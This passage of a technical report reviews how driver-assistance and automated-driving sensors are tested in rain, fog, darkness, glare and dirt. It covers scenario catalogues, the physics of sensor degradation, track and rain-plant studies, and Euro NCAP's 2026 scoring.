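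Both documents concern cars that drive themselves, and JAMA's covers only Level 3 automation or higher. The matrices apply equally to driver assistance, because water weakens a radar signal whoever is responsible for the driving. JAMA expects an automated car to avoid collisions at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, even when its perception is degraded. That pass mark is harder to apply to driver assistance, because a human driver shares the task.

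### Triggering conditions and operating conditions

ISO 21448 approaches the same problem from the design of the system. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", defined as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies (ISO, 2022). These insufficiencies are gaps in the system's specification or performance, so a system can be dangerous even when no part is broken. A triggering condition is the circumstance that turns an insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. For example, if a camera cannot handle very bright and very dark areas in the same image, low sun behind a pedestrian could be the trigger.

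The standard sets out a process for finding such conditions, and the ISO table of contents lists those related to sensors and actuators under a separate heading. These include rain, fog, glare and a blocked lens, but each developer must work out which of them matter for a particular design. A carmaker with a camera behind the windscreen will get a different list from one with a radar in the bumper. The method therefore suits a manufacturer better than a rating programme, which has to put every car through the same tests. ISO has approved a project to replace the 2022 text with a second edition, and the working draft reached stage 20.20, early in the process, on 3 July 2026.

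A third standard, ISO 34503, provides vocabulary. JAMA quotes its 2023 definition of an operational domain as a set of operating conditions, which can include the environment, place, time of day, traffic and road type. Testers can use these descriptions for real roads or for artificial conditions on a track. Shared terms let a manufacturer declare where its system works and let a tester look for scenarios inside or just outside those limits.

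A description in words is not enough for a test, however. JAMA points out that although "rain" is enough for a human reader, an engineer has to translate it into a weaker sensor signal and a more slippery road. ISO has no finished method for doing this for perception sensors. Its project on testing their performance in rain and fog (26846-2) began only on 18 August 2026.

### Scenario databases in use

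Engineers also keep catalogues as files that a simulator can run. For the scenario in which an oncoming car changes lanes into the test car's path, Euro NCAP's protocol refers readers to a public collection that the software company Vector maintains on the code-sharing site GitHub. The files use OpenSCENARIO, a standard format for describing the movements of road users. They contain details for every combination of speeds, which would fill many pages in print.

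MathWorks' *Euro NCAP Test Scenarios for Protocol Specification Years 2026–2028* describes a commercial set of test scenarios for the company's MATLAB software. It covers 27 frontal scenarios: 7 with cars, 8 with pedestrians, 8 with cyclists and 4 with motorcyclists. The software generates a basic "seed" description of each scenario and then variants, so an engineer can test a braking function on hundreds of cases before a car reaches the track. Only 4 scenarios, all with pedestrians, have both day and night versions. The other 23 are set in daytime, and the description doesn't mention rain, fog or dirt.

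The two collections mainly reproduce a test protocol, while other databases start from recordings of traffic. JAMA cites the German PEGASUS project as an example of sorting observed traffic and crash data into scenarios. JAMA objects that public recordings consist mostly of images and paths, and often do not show why a sensor failed. The crash databases that researchers used for Euro NCAP have the same weakness, since none records whether a camera was muddy.

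### How quickly combinations multiply

A catalogue lists each variation only once, so it may look short. The number of possible tests is the product of the number of values for each variation. The next table shows this calculation for the crossing adult, using ranges from the Mega Matrix and the 2026 protocol, with weather reduced to four cases and all clutter to one.

| Parameter | Values | Number | Running product |
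|---|---|---|---|
| Car speed | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 km/h | 6 | 6 |
| Impact position | 10, 25, 50, 75, 90% | 5 | 30 |
| Light | Day, night | 2 | 60 |
| Pedestrian speed | 3, 5, 8 km/h | 3 | 180 |
| Starting distance | Normal, 25% shorter | 2 | 360 |
| Walking direction | Straight, 10° one way, 20° the other | 3 | 1,080 |
| Control of the car | Robot, human driver | 2 | 2,160 |
| Pedestrian | Adult, child | 2 | 4,320 |
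| Clothing | Ordinary, dark, reflective | 3 | 12,960 |
| Weather and dirt | Clear, rain, fog, dirty sensor | 4 | 51,840 |
| Glare | Absent, present | 2 | 103,680 |
| Clutter | Absent, present | 2 | 207,360 |

At ten minutes a test, the full set would take 1,440 days of round-the-clock testing for one car in one scenario. A few combinations, such as low sun in dense fog, hardly ever occur, but leaving them out would not shorten the testing much. Even the full set is coarse, because it includes no tests at 47 km/h or in drizzle.

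Real protocols are growing in the same way. According to Palao and colleagues, the scenario in which a car ahead brakes has gone from four test cases to 77 (eleven speed combinations, each at seven impact positions), before any robustness layer is added. An engineer at AB Dynamics told Autonomous Vehicle International that the 2026 protocols contain more than 1,200 test scenarios, though the company sells test equipment and so has an interest in the work looking difficult.

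### Selection, sampling and pairwise coverage

The simplest way to cut the number of tests is to change one thing at a time. The table has 60 combinations of speed, impact position and light, and 14 variations that can be added to each. Running each combination once without a variation and once with each of the 14 takes 60 × 15 = 900 tests. Euro NCAP does this when it applies a single robustness layer to a scenario. If the car fails, the engineers know which change caused the failure. But no test combines rain with dark clothing and headlamp glare, so a car could pass all 900 and still fail to detect a pedestrian when all three occur together.

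JAMA selects which disturbances to test by physical principle. If several causes disturb a sensor in the same way, it tests only one, provided that the tested range is at least as severe as what the car will encounter. An even film of water and an even layer of snow both weaken a radar's signal at the cover, so water can stand in for snow. This works well as long as the effect depends on physics alone. But camera software that learns from examples may handle one pattern of lost contrast and fail on another that was not in its training data. JAMA's own camera matrix has a column for objects that are not in the training data.

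Sampling draws tests at random. For the crossing adult by day, Euro NCAP's grid has 30 combinations of speed and impact position. The laboratory tests three from the basic part of the grid and two from the harder part to check the manufacturer's predictions for all 30. Suppose, to simplify, that it draws five from the whole grid and that the car falls short of the predictions in three of the 30. The chance that the laboratory finds none of the three is (25 × 24 × 23) ÷ (30 × 29 × 28), or 57%. Random sampling makes it risky to tune a car for only a few points, because nobody knows in advance which will be tested, but it often misses small gaps. Euro NCAP also leaves all the perception layers out of the draw, so sampling cannot reveal a weakness in fog or glare.

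Pairwise coverage is a method from software testing. The tester picks a set of tests in which every value of each parameter appears at least once with every value of every other parameter. The 12 parameters in the table produce 584 such pairs, and a single test covers 66 of them. The set needs at least 30 tests, because the six speeds and five impact positions alone form 30 pairs, but software that generates such sets usually gets close to that minimum. The tester can then replace 207,360 tests with a few dozen that still include fog at least once with each of night, dark clothing and a pedestrian at 8 km/h.

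The method can miss failures that occur only when three values combine. Suppose a car hits the pedestrian only at 60 km/h, at the 10% position, at night. In a set of 30 tests, each pair of speed and impact position appears once, either by day or at night, so the set omits half of the 60 possible combinations. Covering every group of three values takes at least 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 tests. That many tests are manageable in simulation but not on a track, partly because testers can't schedule fog. The simulated results, however, are only as accurate as the model of how fog affects the sensor.

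### Whether a catalogue can be complete

JAMA makes the strongest claim, describing its scenarios as finite and systematically comprehensive. It argues that collecting data can never guarantee completeness, since the next recording may show something new, but that physical principles are limited in number. For example, a radar echo can be too weak, too strong, late or mixed with other echoes, and any new cause of error must act in one of these ways. JAMA has 58 scenarios for conflicts between vehicles and 8 for pedestrians, and has compared its traffic scenarios with German, American and Japanese crash data.

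The claim is sound at the functional level, but partly because the categories are so broad. A pedestrian is either already in the car's path or enters it, so two categories cover every case. JAMA acknowledges that dividing pedestrian behaviour more finely would make completeness harder to demonstrate. Such broad categories are little help in choosing concrete tests, because failures occur at particular parameter values. The comparison with crash data also does not support the perception matrices, because it concerns how road users move, not what the sensors detected. JAMA added pedestrian scenarios only in the fourth version of the framework, in March 2026, and says that car parks and tram tracks may need to follow.

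Defenders of the catalogues can point out that the United Nations principle on which JAMA relies requires automated vehicles to avoid accidents that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A catalogue can be complete by that standard and still omit freak events, and new incidents can extend what counts as foreseeable. This defence is reasonable for weather and dirt, whose physical effects engineers know well. It is weaker for learned software, because a list of physical causes does not show which harmless-looking scenes will cause errors.

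ISO 21448 does not require a complete list of scenarios. ASAM, an association that standardises formats for vehicle testing, explains in its report *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* that the developer must show that the function is safe in known scenarios and that it is sufficiently unlikely to meet an unknown, unsafe one. The second part is hard to prove. JAMA cites an estimate that demonstrating the safety of automated driving with 95% confidence takes about 11 billion miles on the road, and the driving would have to be repeated if the system were modified.

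Euro NCAP claims much less. Palao and colleagues write that the variations cover only a subset of real conditions, and that a good result indicates consistent performance within a defined range. That can be enough for a rating, which has to distinguish better cars from worse ones but does not have to prove that any car is safe. The variations tested must still resemble those left out. For rain, fog and dirt, that resemblance depends on how much each reduces what a camera or radar can detect.

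## Measuring what cameras and radar lose in darkness, glare, rain and fog

A sensor loses range in bad conditions because less of the useful signal reaches it or something else drowns that signal out. Engineers can calculate the loss in fog with a short formula, but for darkness, glare and rain, physics allows only a rough estimate, so they have to take measurements to get a more precise figure.

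### Fog

Fog droplets scatter some of the light travelling from a pedestrian to the camera, which dims the pedestrian. They also scatter daylight towards the camera, which lays a grey veil over the image. Li, Bamminger and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Rainfall and Illumination on Automotive Sensors Detection Performance*, describe both effects with Koschmieder's model, which gives the brightness of each point in the image:

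brightness in fog = exp(−σd) × brightness in clear air + (1 − exp(−σd)) × brightness of the fog

A pedestrian and a wall just behind are at almost the same distance from the camera, so fog adds almost the same amount of scattered light to both. The difference in brightness between them, which the software needs to tell them apart, shrinks to exp(−σd) times its clear-air value. Here d is the distance in metres and σ, the extinction coefficient, measures how much light the fog removes per metre.

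The extinction coefficient σ can be calculated from visibility. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, defines visibility as the distance at which an object's contrast drops to 5% of its clear-air value. Since exp(−3) is about 5%, σ is about 3 divided by the visibility. When visibility is 100 metres, σ is about 0.03 per metre, and an object 50 metres away keeps exp(−1.5), or about 22%, of its contrast.

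Suppose the software can detect a pedestrian as long as 20% of the clear-air contrast remains. It then detects the pedestrian at up to 54 metres when visibility is 100 metres, and up to 27 metres when visibility is 50 metres. Dull clothing shortens these distances further. If the pedestrian's clothes stand out only half as well in clear air, the software needs 40% of that contrast to remain, and the distances fall to 31 and 15 metres.

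A lidar's light crosses the fog twice, so its echo shrinks with exp(−2σd), where σ is the fog's extinction coefficient and d is the distance to the object. If σ is the same for the laser as for daylight, the echo from an object 50 metres away is only 5% as strong as in clear air. Droplets close to the lidar also send back echoes. Some of the echoes that appear lost are still in the lidar's raw signal. *Fog-FWL* (2026), a lidar dataset, shows that the conventional method of looking for peaks in the returning light discards most of the echoes from objects in dense fog.

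Fog hardly weakens radar waves because its droplets are much smaller than the wavelength. The droplets measure 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre, while a 77 GHz radar has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. *FogDrive* leaves its radar data unchanged for this reason. The argument covers fog in the air, but not moisture that may settle on the radar's cover.

### Darkness and glare

A camera's image sensor counts particles of light, and the count varies randomly by about its square root. A pixel that collects 10,000 particles has a random error of 100, or 1%, and one that collects 100 has an error of 10%. A dark street at 1 lux has 1/2,000 of the light of daylight at 2,000 lux, so the signal-to-noise ratio at the same exposure is lower by a factor of about 45.

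In the dark, a camera can expose each image for longer, but a car at 50 km/h travels 46 centimetres in a thirtieth of a second, which blurs nearby objects. The camera can also amplify the signal, but this amplifies the noise too. Headlamps help most at short range. Apart from the effect of beam shape, a pedestrian at 60 metres receives a quarter of the light that reaches one at 30 metres.

Glare from a headlamp or the sun can exceed a camera's dynamic range, the ratio between the brightest and darkest parts of a scene that it can record in one image. The camera must then either overexpose the area around the light or leave a pedestrian beside it almost black. Light also scatters inside the lens and windscreen, which adds a veil of stray light to the image, much as fog does. If the background has a brightness of 2 and the pedestrian 1, the difference is 50%. If stray light adds 8 to both,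 the values become 10 and 9, and the difference falls to 10%. Dirt and scratches on the glass increase this scattering.

### Rain and water on the sensor

Raindrops are typically 0.5 to 5 millimetres across, much larger than fog droplets. Falling drops scatter light, but drops on the windscreen can degrade the image more, because each acts as a small lens that bends light from the wrong part of the scene into the camera. Wipers clear these drops, but new ones land between wipes.

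For radar, raindrops are about as large as the wavelength, so they absorb and scatter the signal. Li and colleagues give the standard equation for a radar echo. Leaving out the terms that do not depend on distance or rain, it is:

received power ∝ exp(−2γr) ÷ r⁴

Here r is the distance to the object and γ is how much the rain weakens the signal per metre. Because the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, a large loss of signal reduces range comparatively little. If a film of water on the radar's cover halves the power on the way out and again on the way back, a quarter of the echo remains. The radar can then detect the same object at up to 71% of the original distance, since 0.71⁴ is about a quarter. Li and colleagues cite a simulation with a larger loss, in which rain of 150 mm/h reduced detection range to 45% of normal.

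Rain also reflects the radar signal. The beam widens with distance and takes in more rain, so an object's echo becomes harder to separate from the rain's. A pedestrian's echo is much weaker than a car's, so it gets lost among the rain's echoes at a shorter distance.

### What a shorter detection distance costs

The loss of a few metres of detection distance can matter a great deal or not at all. Take a car travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary pedestrian, and assume that half a second passes between detection and full braking. The car covers 6.9 metres in that time. Braking at 9 m/s² on a dry road, it needs another 10.7 metres to stop, or 17.6 metres in total. If it detects the pedestrian any later, the impact speed follows from:

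impact speed² = 13.9² − 2 × braking × (detection distance − 6.9)

with speeds in metres per second. The table gives the results for a dry road and for a slippery one where the car can brake at only 5 m/s².

| Detection distance | Impact speed, dry road | Impact speed, slippery road |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 0 km/h | 0 km/h |
| 30 m | 0 km/h | 0 km/h |
| 20 m | 0 km/h | 28 km/h |
| 15 m | 25 km/h | 38 km/h |
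| 12 m | 36 km/h | 43 km/h |
| 10 m | 42 km/h | 46 km/h |

On the dry road, the car can still avoid the pedestrian if its detection distance falls from 40 metres to 20. If it falls to 12 metres, the car hits the pedestrian at 36 km/h. A track test that records only whether the car stopped would miss the drop from 40 to 20 metres, so engineers also measure the sensors directly.

### How engineers measure the loss

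To check a sensor's readings, engineers need the target's true position, or "ground truth". On a track, they put satellite receivers in the test car and the target. With corrections from a base station and data from motion sensors, the receivers can measure the distance between the two to within about 2 centimetres.

Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, set out a procedure for turning the recordings into scores:

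1. For every output of the sensor, they record the time and the position and speed of each object that it reports. If it reports none, they record the time alone.
2. They calculate where the target really was at that moment by interpolating between the satellite measurements.
3. They keep only the reported object closest to the true position. They discard it too if it is off by more than 5 metres and by more than 15% of the true distance.
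4. They subtract the true values from the reported ones to get the errors in position and speed, both along the road and across it.
5. They divide the approach into bands of distance and calculate a detection rate for each, which is the share of the sensor's outputs that include the target.

For example, a car closing at 50 km/h crosses a 10-metre band in 0.72 seconds. A camera that produces an output every 50 milliseconds produces about 14 in that time. If 10 of them include the target, the detection rate is 71%. A single run gives only a coarse figure, so the researchers combine repeated runs.

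The matching rule is loose. At 20 metres, an object reported 4 metres from the target still counts as a detection of the target. This does little harm on an empty track, but when the test adds clutter, a sensor that misses the target and reports a nearby sign could get credit for detecting the target.

Engineers also have to read detection rate and error together, because they can calculate error only when the sensor has detected something. A sensor that misses everything that is hard to detect may therefore appear more accurate.

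Satellite receivers work less well in ordinary traffic because the other cars do not carry them. IDIADA, the Spanish test company where Perez works, is therefore developing high-precision sensors that engineers can fit temporarily to a car as a reference, according to Doctorats Industrials' *An industrial doctorate from Applus+ IDIADA faces the challenge*. The same rain or fog that affects the car's own sensors may also affect these reference sensors.

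### Night, clutter and changed movement on IDIADA's track

Perez and colleagues used this procedure to compare Euro NCAP's standard tests with its robustness layers. Most of the team work at IDIADA, and one works at Euro NCAP.

The test car was a four-door saloon with one camera and one long-range radar. The camera was mounted in the middle of the windscreen, had a 52-degree field of view, and came with its own detection software. The radar, a production model, was mounted in the front grille. It had a narrow beam that extended 9 degrees to either side and reached up to 250 metres, and a wide beam that extended 60 degrees to either side and reached up to 20 metres. Robots drove the car so that each run followed the same path.

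All the targets were cars. The scenarios included a stationary car ahead, an oncoming car, a car whose path the test car crossed while turning, and a car crossing from the side. The team repeated the standard tests with one change at a time: night, clutter, or a different speed, acceleration, starting position or direction of the target.

Darkness degraded sensing the most. At night, the camera detected the target in a clearly smaller share of its outputs and measured the target's distance and speed less accurately. Radar was largely unaffected.

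Changing the direction the target faced also made the camera detect it less often at 100 to 150 metres and misjudge its distance more at shorter range. The radar's sideways position error changed when the stationary car stood at an angle, perhaps because a different part of the body returned the strongest echo. In a few tests, clutter and changes in target speed slightly changed the radar's distance error. No other variation significantly affected the camera.

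Euro NCAP separates layers that test perception from layers that test how the car decides and reacts. A change in the target's direction belongs to the decision layers, but these findings show that it also altered what the sensors reported. Perez and colleagues do not expect this to affect the rating, which scores the whole car, but an engineer cannot rely on a layer's label to explain why a car failed.

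In the crossing scenario, neither sensor detected the target early enough in most runs to show whether the variations mattered. The result reflects the choice of sensors more than the variations, because the camera's view was too narrow and a car would need extra radars at its corners.

The team concludes that manufacturers can meet most of the new requirements by tuning the software that decides when to brake. Tuning is a one-time development cost, whereas a better sensor adds to the cost of every car. Their conclusion is plausible for the changes in movement, where the losses were small. At 80 km/h, a car with the half-second delay assumed above needs only 39 metres to stop on a dry road, so missing some detections beyond 100 metres need not cause a crash.

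The conclusion is harder to accept for darkness. Tuning cannot recover an object the camera has missed. Radar may still detect it if it is a car, but a pedestrian returns a much weaker echo. The study included no pedestrians, so its reassuring conclusion does not extend to someone in dark clothes on an unlit road. The researchers expect the camera's losses at night to push carmakers and suppliers towards better cameras. They mention two types that work better in low light, but say their use in cars is still mainly limited to academic research.

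The study also did not test rain, fog, dirt or glare, because Euro NCAP leaves these mainly to field data. Based on earlier research, Perez and colleagues expect weather and changes in the target's appearance to have a significant effect. They did not vary the target's appearance because detection software is trained on real people and vehicles and may not recognise an altered dummy.

### Sensors under artificial rain

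Researchers create artificial rain by spraying water from towers or overhead pipes. Stowe, Beale and colleagues, in *A Method for the Characterization of Perception Sensors*, did this for NHTSA with a moving test car and a moving target car. The test car dropped back until its sensors lost the target, then closed the gap again. The table shows the greatest distance, in metres, at which each sensor detected the target.

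| Sensor | Data sheet | Dry | Rain | Change in rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera with detection software | 250 | 133 | 116 | −13% |
| Lidar, 32 beams | 100 | 38 | 29 | −22% |
| Lidar, solid state | 600 | 145 | 114 | −22% |
| Radar, 24 GHz, short range | 95 | 98 | 25 | −75% |
| Radar, 77 GHz, short range | 64 | 66 | 66 | 0% |
| Radar, 77 GHz, long range, wide beam | 100 | 102 | 101 | −2% |
| Radar, 77 GHz, long range, narrow beam | 250 | 203 | 203 | 0% |

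Stowe and colleagues write that rain shortened the range of all nine sensors they tested by at least 10%, but in their own figures the range of the 77 GHz radars hardly changed. The difference between the camera's range on its data sheet and its range on the dry track was much larger than the range it lost in the wet.

The researchers suspect that the 24 GHz radar's large loss in rain occurred because its tracking software dropped the target. That radar reported finished objects, while the 77 GHz radars reported raw points, so the result does not show that 24 GHz is unsuitable for rain. The researchers used the satellite position to decide which raw points belonged to the target car. Software in a real car does not have that help and may need many more points to recognise a vehicle. The figures for lidar and 77 GHz radar are therefore upper limits, while those for the camera are closer to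 real performance in a car.

Li and colleagues tested a camera, a radar and a 16-beam lidar at an outdoor rain plant in Austria that covers 100 metres of track. They drove seven manoeuvres, such as following a car and letting another cut in, at two speeds and with three repetitions each. By day, they tested on a dry road, on a wet road, and in rain of 25 and 100 mm/h. At night, under good artificial lighting, they tested on a dry road and in rain of 25 mm/h. Each sensor produced more than 80,000 detections.

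The main measure was the error in the target's sideways position, which matters for judging whether a car is in the same lane. The range containing the middle half of the camera's errors widened from 15 centimetres on a dry day to 24 in heavy rain. The lidar's widened from 22 to 38 centimetres, but the radar's only from 33 to 36. The camera made 55% more extreme errors on a dry night than on a dry day, even though the track was well lit.

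The camera's average error rose from about 2 centimetres on a dry day to 9 on a rainy night. Li and colleagues stress that this is a 4.6-fold increase, but 9 centimetres is very little in a lane more than 3 metres wide. The averages also follow no clear order. The camera did worst on a wet road without rain, at 11 centimetres, and best in moderate rain, at 1 centimetre. Li and colleagues suggest that reflections from standing water may explain the larger error. But moderate rain is unlikely to improve a camera's accuracy, so differences of a few centimetres may be due to chance or to the reference system.

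That system used sensors on the roof of the test car because the manoeuvres involved several vehicles. It was accurate to 3 centimetres sideways and 13 centimetres along the road when checked against satellite positioning, but it was also exposed to the rain. The experiment is therefore more convincing about the ranking of the sensors than about their exact errors. It also does not measure how much detection distance a car loses in rain, because the rain covered only a short stretch of track.

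### Dirt, wear and poor repairs

Newer work for NHTSA deals with lasting damage rather than weather. In *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) covered two cameras, five radars and four lidars with samples that imitated dirt, wear or poor repairs at three levels of severity. They sandblasted clear plastic to imitate a pitted lens and used silicone sealant to imitate tree sap. For radar, they prepared bumper material with substances such as fillers and epoxy.

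Road grime and improper repairs greatly reduced the sensors' range and the number of points they returned. So although radar did well in darkness and fog, a radar behind a badly repaired bumper loses signal in any weather. The imitation tree sap did less harm and sometimes strengthened the signal by acting as a lens.

In some tests, position errors became smaller when the researchers degraded the sensor. They think the dirt or damage filtered out weak signals and left only those from the most prominent parts of the target car. Reporting only position errors would have made this look like an improvement.

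The team also tested complete cars with degraded sensors. Some functions shut down, some performed worse and others were unaffected, depending on how the car processed the signals and whether another sensor could take over. So a loss measured on one sensor does not predict how the car will behave.

### AAA's rain test on whole cars

The best-known test of complete cars in artificial rain is reported in *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), by the American motoring association AAA. The test used four popular 2020 models: a Buick Enclave, a Hyundai Santa Fe, a Toyota RAV4 and a Volkswagen Tiguan. A nozzle sprayed a litre of water a minute over the windscreen while the wipers ran at a medium setting. On a windscreen of 1.2 square metres, that would be equivalent to 50 millimetres of rain an hour.

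The road stayed dry. AAA did not aim the spray at the radar because the radar's position differs from car to car and rain should in theory affect it little. The test therefore measured the effect of water in front of the camera, but not the loss of grip or the wet radar cover that come with real rain.

In the braking test, each car approached a stationary dummy car at 25 and 35 mph (40 and 56 km/h). AAA planned four dry and four wet runs at each speed. It left the Tiguan out of the results after learning that the car's automatic emergency braking used only radar.

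| Car | Collisions at 40 km/h, dry | Collisions at 40 km/h, wet | Collisions at 56 km/h, dry | Collisions at 56 km/h, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buick Enclave | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Hyundai Santa Fe | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Toyota RAV4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

AAA reported that 17% of wet runs ended in a collision at the lower speed and 33% at the higher one. The 17% figure includes in its total two runs that AAA cancelled to spare the RAV4 further damage, and without them it is 20%. More importantly, five of the six wet collisions involved the RAV4. The Buick hit the target more often in the dry than in the wet, and the Hyundai never hit it. The results show that water on the windscreen can badly affect one design, but they do not give a collision rate for cars in general.

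The RAV4's recordings also show that an early warning does not guarantee that the car will stop in time. In both wet runs at 40 km/h, the car warned the driver about 24 metres before the target, as it had in the dry. In one, it began to brake only 7 metres away, compared with about 18 metres in the dry, and hit the target at 12 km/h. In the other, it began to brake at the usual distance but still hit the target at 19 km/h. The radar, which was dry, may have triggered the warning while the camera failed to confirm the target or lost it later, but AAA's measurements cannot establish this.

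Lane keeping was affected more widely. At 45 mph (72 km/h), the cars crossed a lane marking in 11 of 16 wet runs. The Tiguan left the lane in all four of its wet runs and the RAV4 in two, though the RAV4 also did so in one of its four dry runs. This is consistent with the sensors' limits, since radar cannot detect painted lines and so cannot help when the camera's view is poor.

AAA also stamped a pattern of dirt and insect remains on the glass in front of the cameras. No car hit the target in these tests, and AAA found no harm to lane keeping. The stamp makes the test fair by applying the same pattern to every car, but a single pattern provides little evidence about the effects of thicker or more even dirt.

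### How artificial rain differs from natural rain

Laboratories usually describe their rain in millimetres per hour, but the setting on the equipment may be wrong. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by the ROADVIEW project at two facilities, CARISSMA in Germany and PAVIN in France.

| Facility | Setting (mm/h) | Measured (mm/h) | Difference |
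|---|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 | −13% |
| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 | −30% |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 | −38% |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 | +12% |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 | −22% |
| PAVIN | 101 | 83 | −18% |
| PAVIN | 175 | 139 | −21% |

Two laboratories that both reported a test at 50 mm/h would thus have used 31 and 39 mm/h.

The rain also varies within a facility. Xia and colleagues measured it at 45 points in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long, beneath three nozzles on their "drizzle" setting. The average along five parallel paths ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 mm/h. Two neighbouring paths, roughly half a metre apart, averaged 11.3 and 6.4 mm/h. A car driving slightly to one side of the previous car's path could therefore meet little more than half as much rain.

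Artificial rain of the right intensity may still have the wrong drop sizes and speeds. In natural rain, large drops fall faster than small ones. The nozzles produced too many small, slow drops, and in some places size and speed were barely related. If the same amount of water falls as drops of half the diameter, there are eight times as many, each blocking a quarter of the area, so together they block twice as much light. If they also fall at half the speed, twice as many are in the air at any moment, and they block four times as much light. Artificial rain may therefore impair a camera or lidar more than natural rain of the same measured intensity.

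The team scored realism by comparing the sizes and speeds of the artificial drops with more than 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain, which they had collected over a year in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou. A perfect match would score 1, and the two paths they recommend for testing scored 0.43 and 0.46. They also compared the lidar echoes from a dummy 20 metres away with 728 sets of recordings made in natural rain with the same type of lidar and dummy.

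Differences in the drops may explain some contradictory results. In one experiment that Xia and colleagues cite, a lidar lost points on the target as the rain grew heavier but regained some of them at 120 mm/h, apparently because the facility had switched nozzles. A reader who considered only the rain's intensity could wrongly conclude that lidar performs better in a cloudburst than in heavy rain.

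The comparison with natural rain has two large gaps. The reference samples stop at 20 mm/h, below the lighter of the two settings Li and colleagues used, and the check on sensor responses covers only lidar. Xia and colleagues left out cameras because exposure, background and lighting affect the image too much, and radar because it produces too few points. The study therefore does not establish whether a camera, the sensor on which most driver assistance systems depend, loses as much under the nozzles as on a rainy road.

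### Fog chambers, simulated fog, lamps and spray

Fog chambers allow testing without waiting for fog, but they are usually too short to reproduce a long view through thin fog. Because contrast depends on σ multiplied by d, a laboratory can make the fog thicker and move the target closer. In fog with 20 metres of visibility, a pedestrian at 10 metres keeps 22% of the contrast, the same as one at 50 metres when visibility is 100 metres. But the nearer pedestrian appears five times as tall in the image, which makes detection much easier than in the real task. The chamber's fog must also have droplets like those of natural fog and stay even throughout the test. *Fog-FWL* does not yet include recordings in natural fog.

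Simulated images avoid these limits. A program adds fog to a clear image by applying Koschmieder's equation to each point, whose distance is already known. *FogDrive* provides each scene in clear air and with about 165, 100 and 50 metres of visibility. Every other detail stays the same, so an engineer can attribute a missed pedestrian to the fog. However, the basic equation describes even fog in daylight and leaves out the glow of headlamps in fog at night and the moisture on the windscreen.

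According to the review *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025), researchers often add simulated fog to camera and lidar recordings to test how well radar can compensate. Leaving the radar data unchanged in these tests is easier to justify for fog than for rain.

Low sun is difficult to imitate with a lamp. The sun is so far away that its direction and brightness stay almost constant as a car drives along a straight road. When a car goes from 100 metres away from a lamp to 50, the light reaching the windscreen becomes four times as bright and its angle changes. Oncoming headlamps are easier to reproduce because real ones are also close to the road and get brighter as the car approaches.

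Tyre spray is another problem because it hangs behind the vehicle ahead, in the sensors' line of sight to it. The spray's density depends on that vehicle's speed, its tyres and the depth of water on the road. A test with an overhead rain rig and a stationary dummy does not reproduce this spray.

### Why a fair test is hard to repeat

A rating programme must treat every car alike, but the same weather equipment can affect cars differently. A spray aimed at the windscreen disadvantages a car that relies on its camera, but not one that relies on radar. Overhead rain reaches both the windscreen in front of the camera and a radar low in the grille, but in different amounts, and outdoors the wind changes those amounts from run to run. One car's medium wiper speed may also clear the glass more often than another's.

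The length of the rain plant also limits the test. At 80 km/h, a car crosses a 100-metre plant in 4.5 seconds. If the target stands at the far end, there are 100 metres of rain between it and the sensors when the car enters, but only 20 metres shortly before the impact. If the target stands beyond the end, part of the view is dry. Measuring a camera's range at 150 metres would require at least 150 metres of uniform rain.

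Testers can remove some of the variation by running each car dry and wet in quick succession, as AAA did. This keeps the target, track and daylight nearly the same, but it doesn't ensure that the next car gets the same rain. For that, the laboratory has to measure the rain along each car's path and report the uncertainty, as Xia and colleagues propose. Paola Iacomussi, a researcher at Italy's national metrology institute, similarly argues in AutoSens' *Measuring Trust* that trustworthy perception depends on understanding uncertainty and calibration as well as on adding scenarios and sensors.

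Testers also have to repeat each test many times to detect occasional failures. If a car hits the target in a quarter of all wet runs, it has a 32% chance (0.75⁴) of passing four in a row. Testers would need 11 runs to reduce the chance of the car passing every run below 5%, for one car at one speed in one kind of rain.

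## What Euro NCAP's 2026 rating asks for and how many points it gives

Weather is hard to reproduce fairly on a track, so Euro NCAP's 2026 rating relies on manufacturers' field data to assess its effects. The more points this data can earn, the more it can affect a car's star rating.

### The four stages and the stars

Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) awards up to 100 points in each of four stages. Safe Driving covers seat belts, driver monitoring and assistance such as adaptive cruise control. Crash Avoidance covers AEB and lane support. Crash Protection covers the traditional crash tests, and Post-Crash Safety covers emergency calls and rescue.

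A car's weakest stage determines its star rating, so full marks in the crash tests cannot make up for poor braking. Five stars require 80 points in every stage, and each star fewer lowers the threshold by 10 points. To give manufacturers time to adapt, Euro NCAP requires only 70 points in Crash Avoidance for five stars in 2026, rising to 80 from 2027. A car that falls just short in one of the first three stages can also use up to 5 surplus points from a neighbouring stage.

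Within Crash Avoidance, frontal collisions are worth 60 points, with 40 for scenarios involving cars and motorcycles and 20 for those involving pedestrians and cyclists. Lane departures and low-speed collisions are worth 20 points each.

### Standard range, extended range and robustness layers

Each frontal scenario is a grid that combines the test car's speeds with either impact positions or the other vehicle's speeds. The standard range covers the combinations that Euro NCAP treats as basic performance. The extended range adds harder ones, such as higher speeds or a collision that would involve only the edge of the car. Robustness layers change another condition in the standard-range tests, such as the light or the pedestrian's direction.

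Of the 60 points for frontal collisions, 48 are for the standard range, 6 for the extended range and 6 for robustness layers. Palao and colleagues describe this 80/10/10 split as the general principle.

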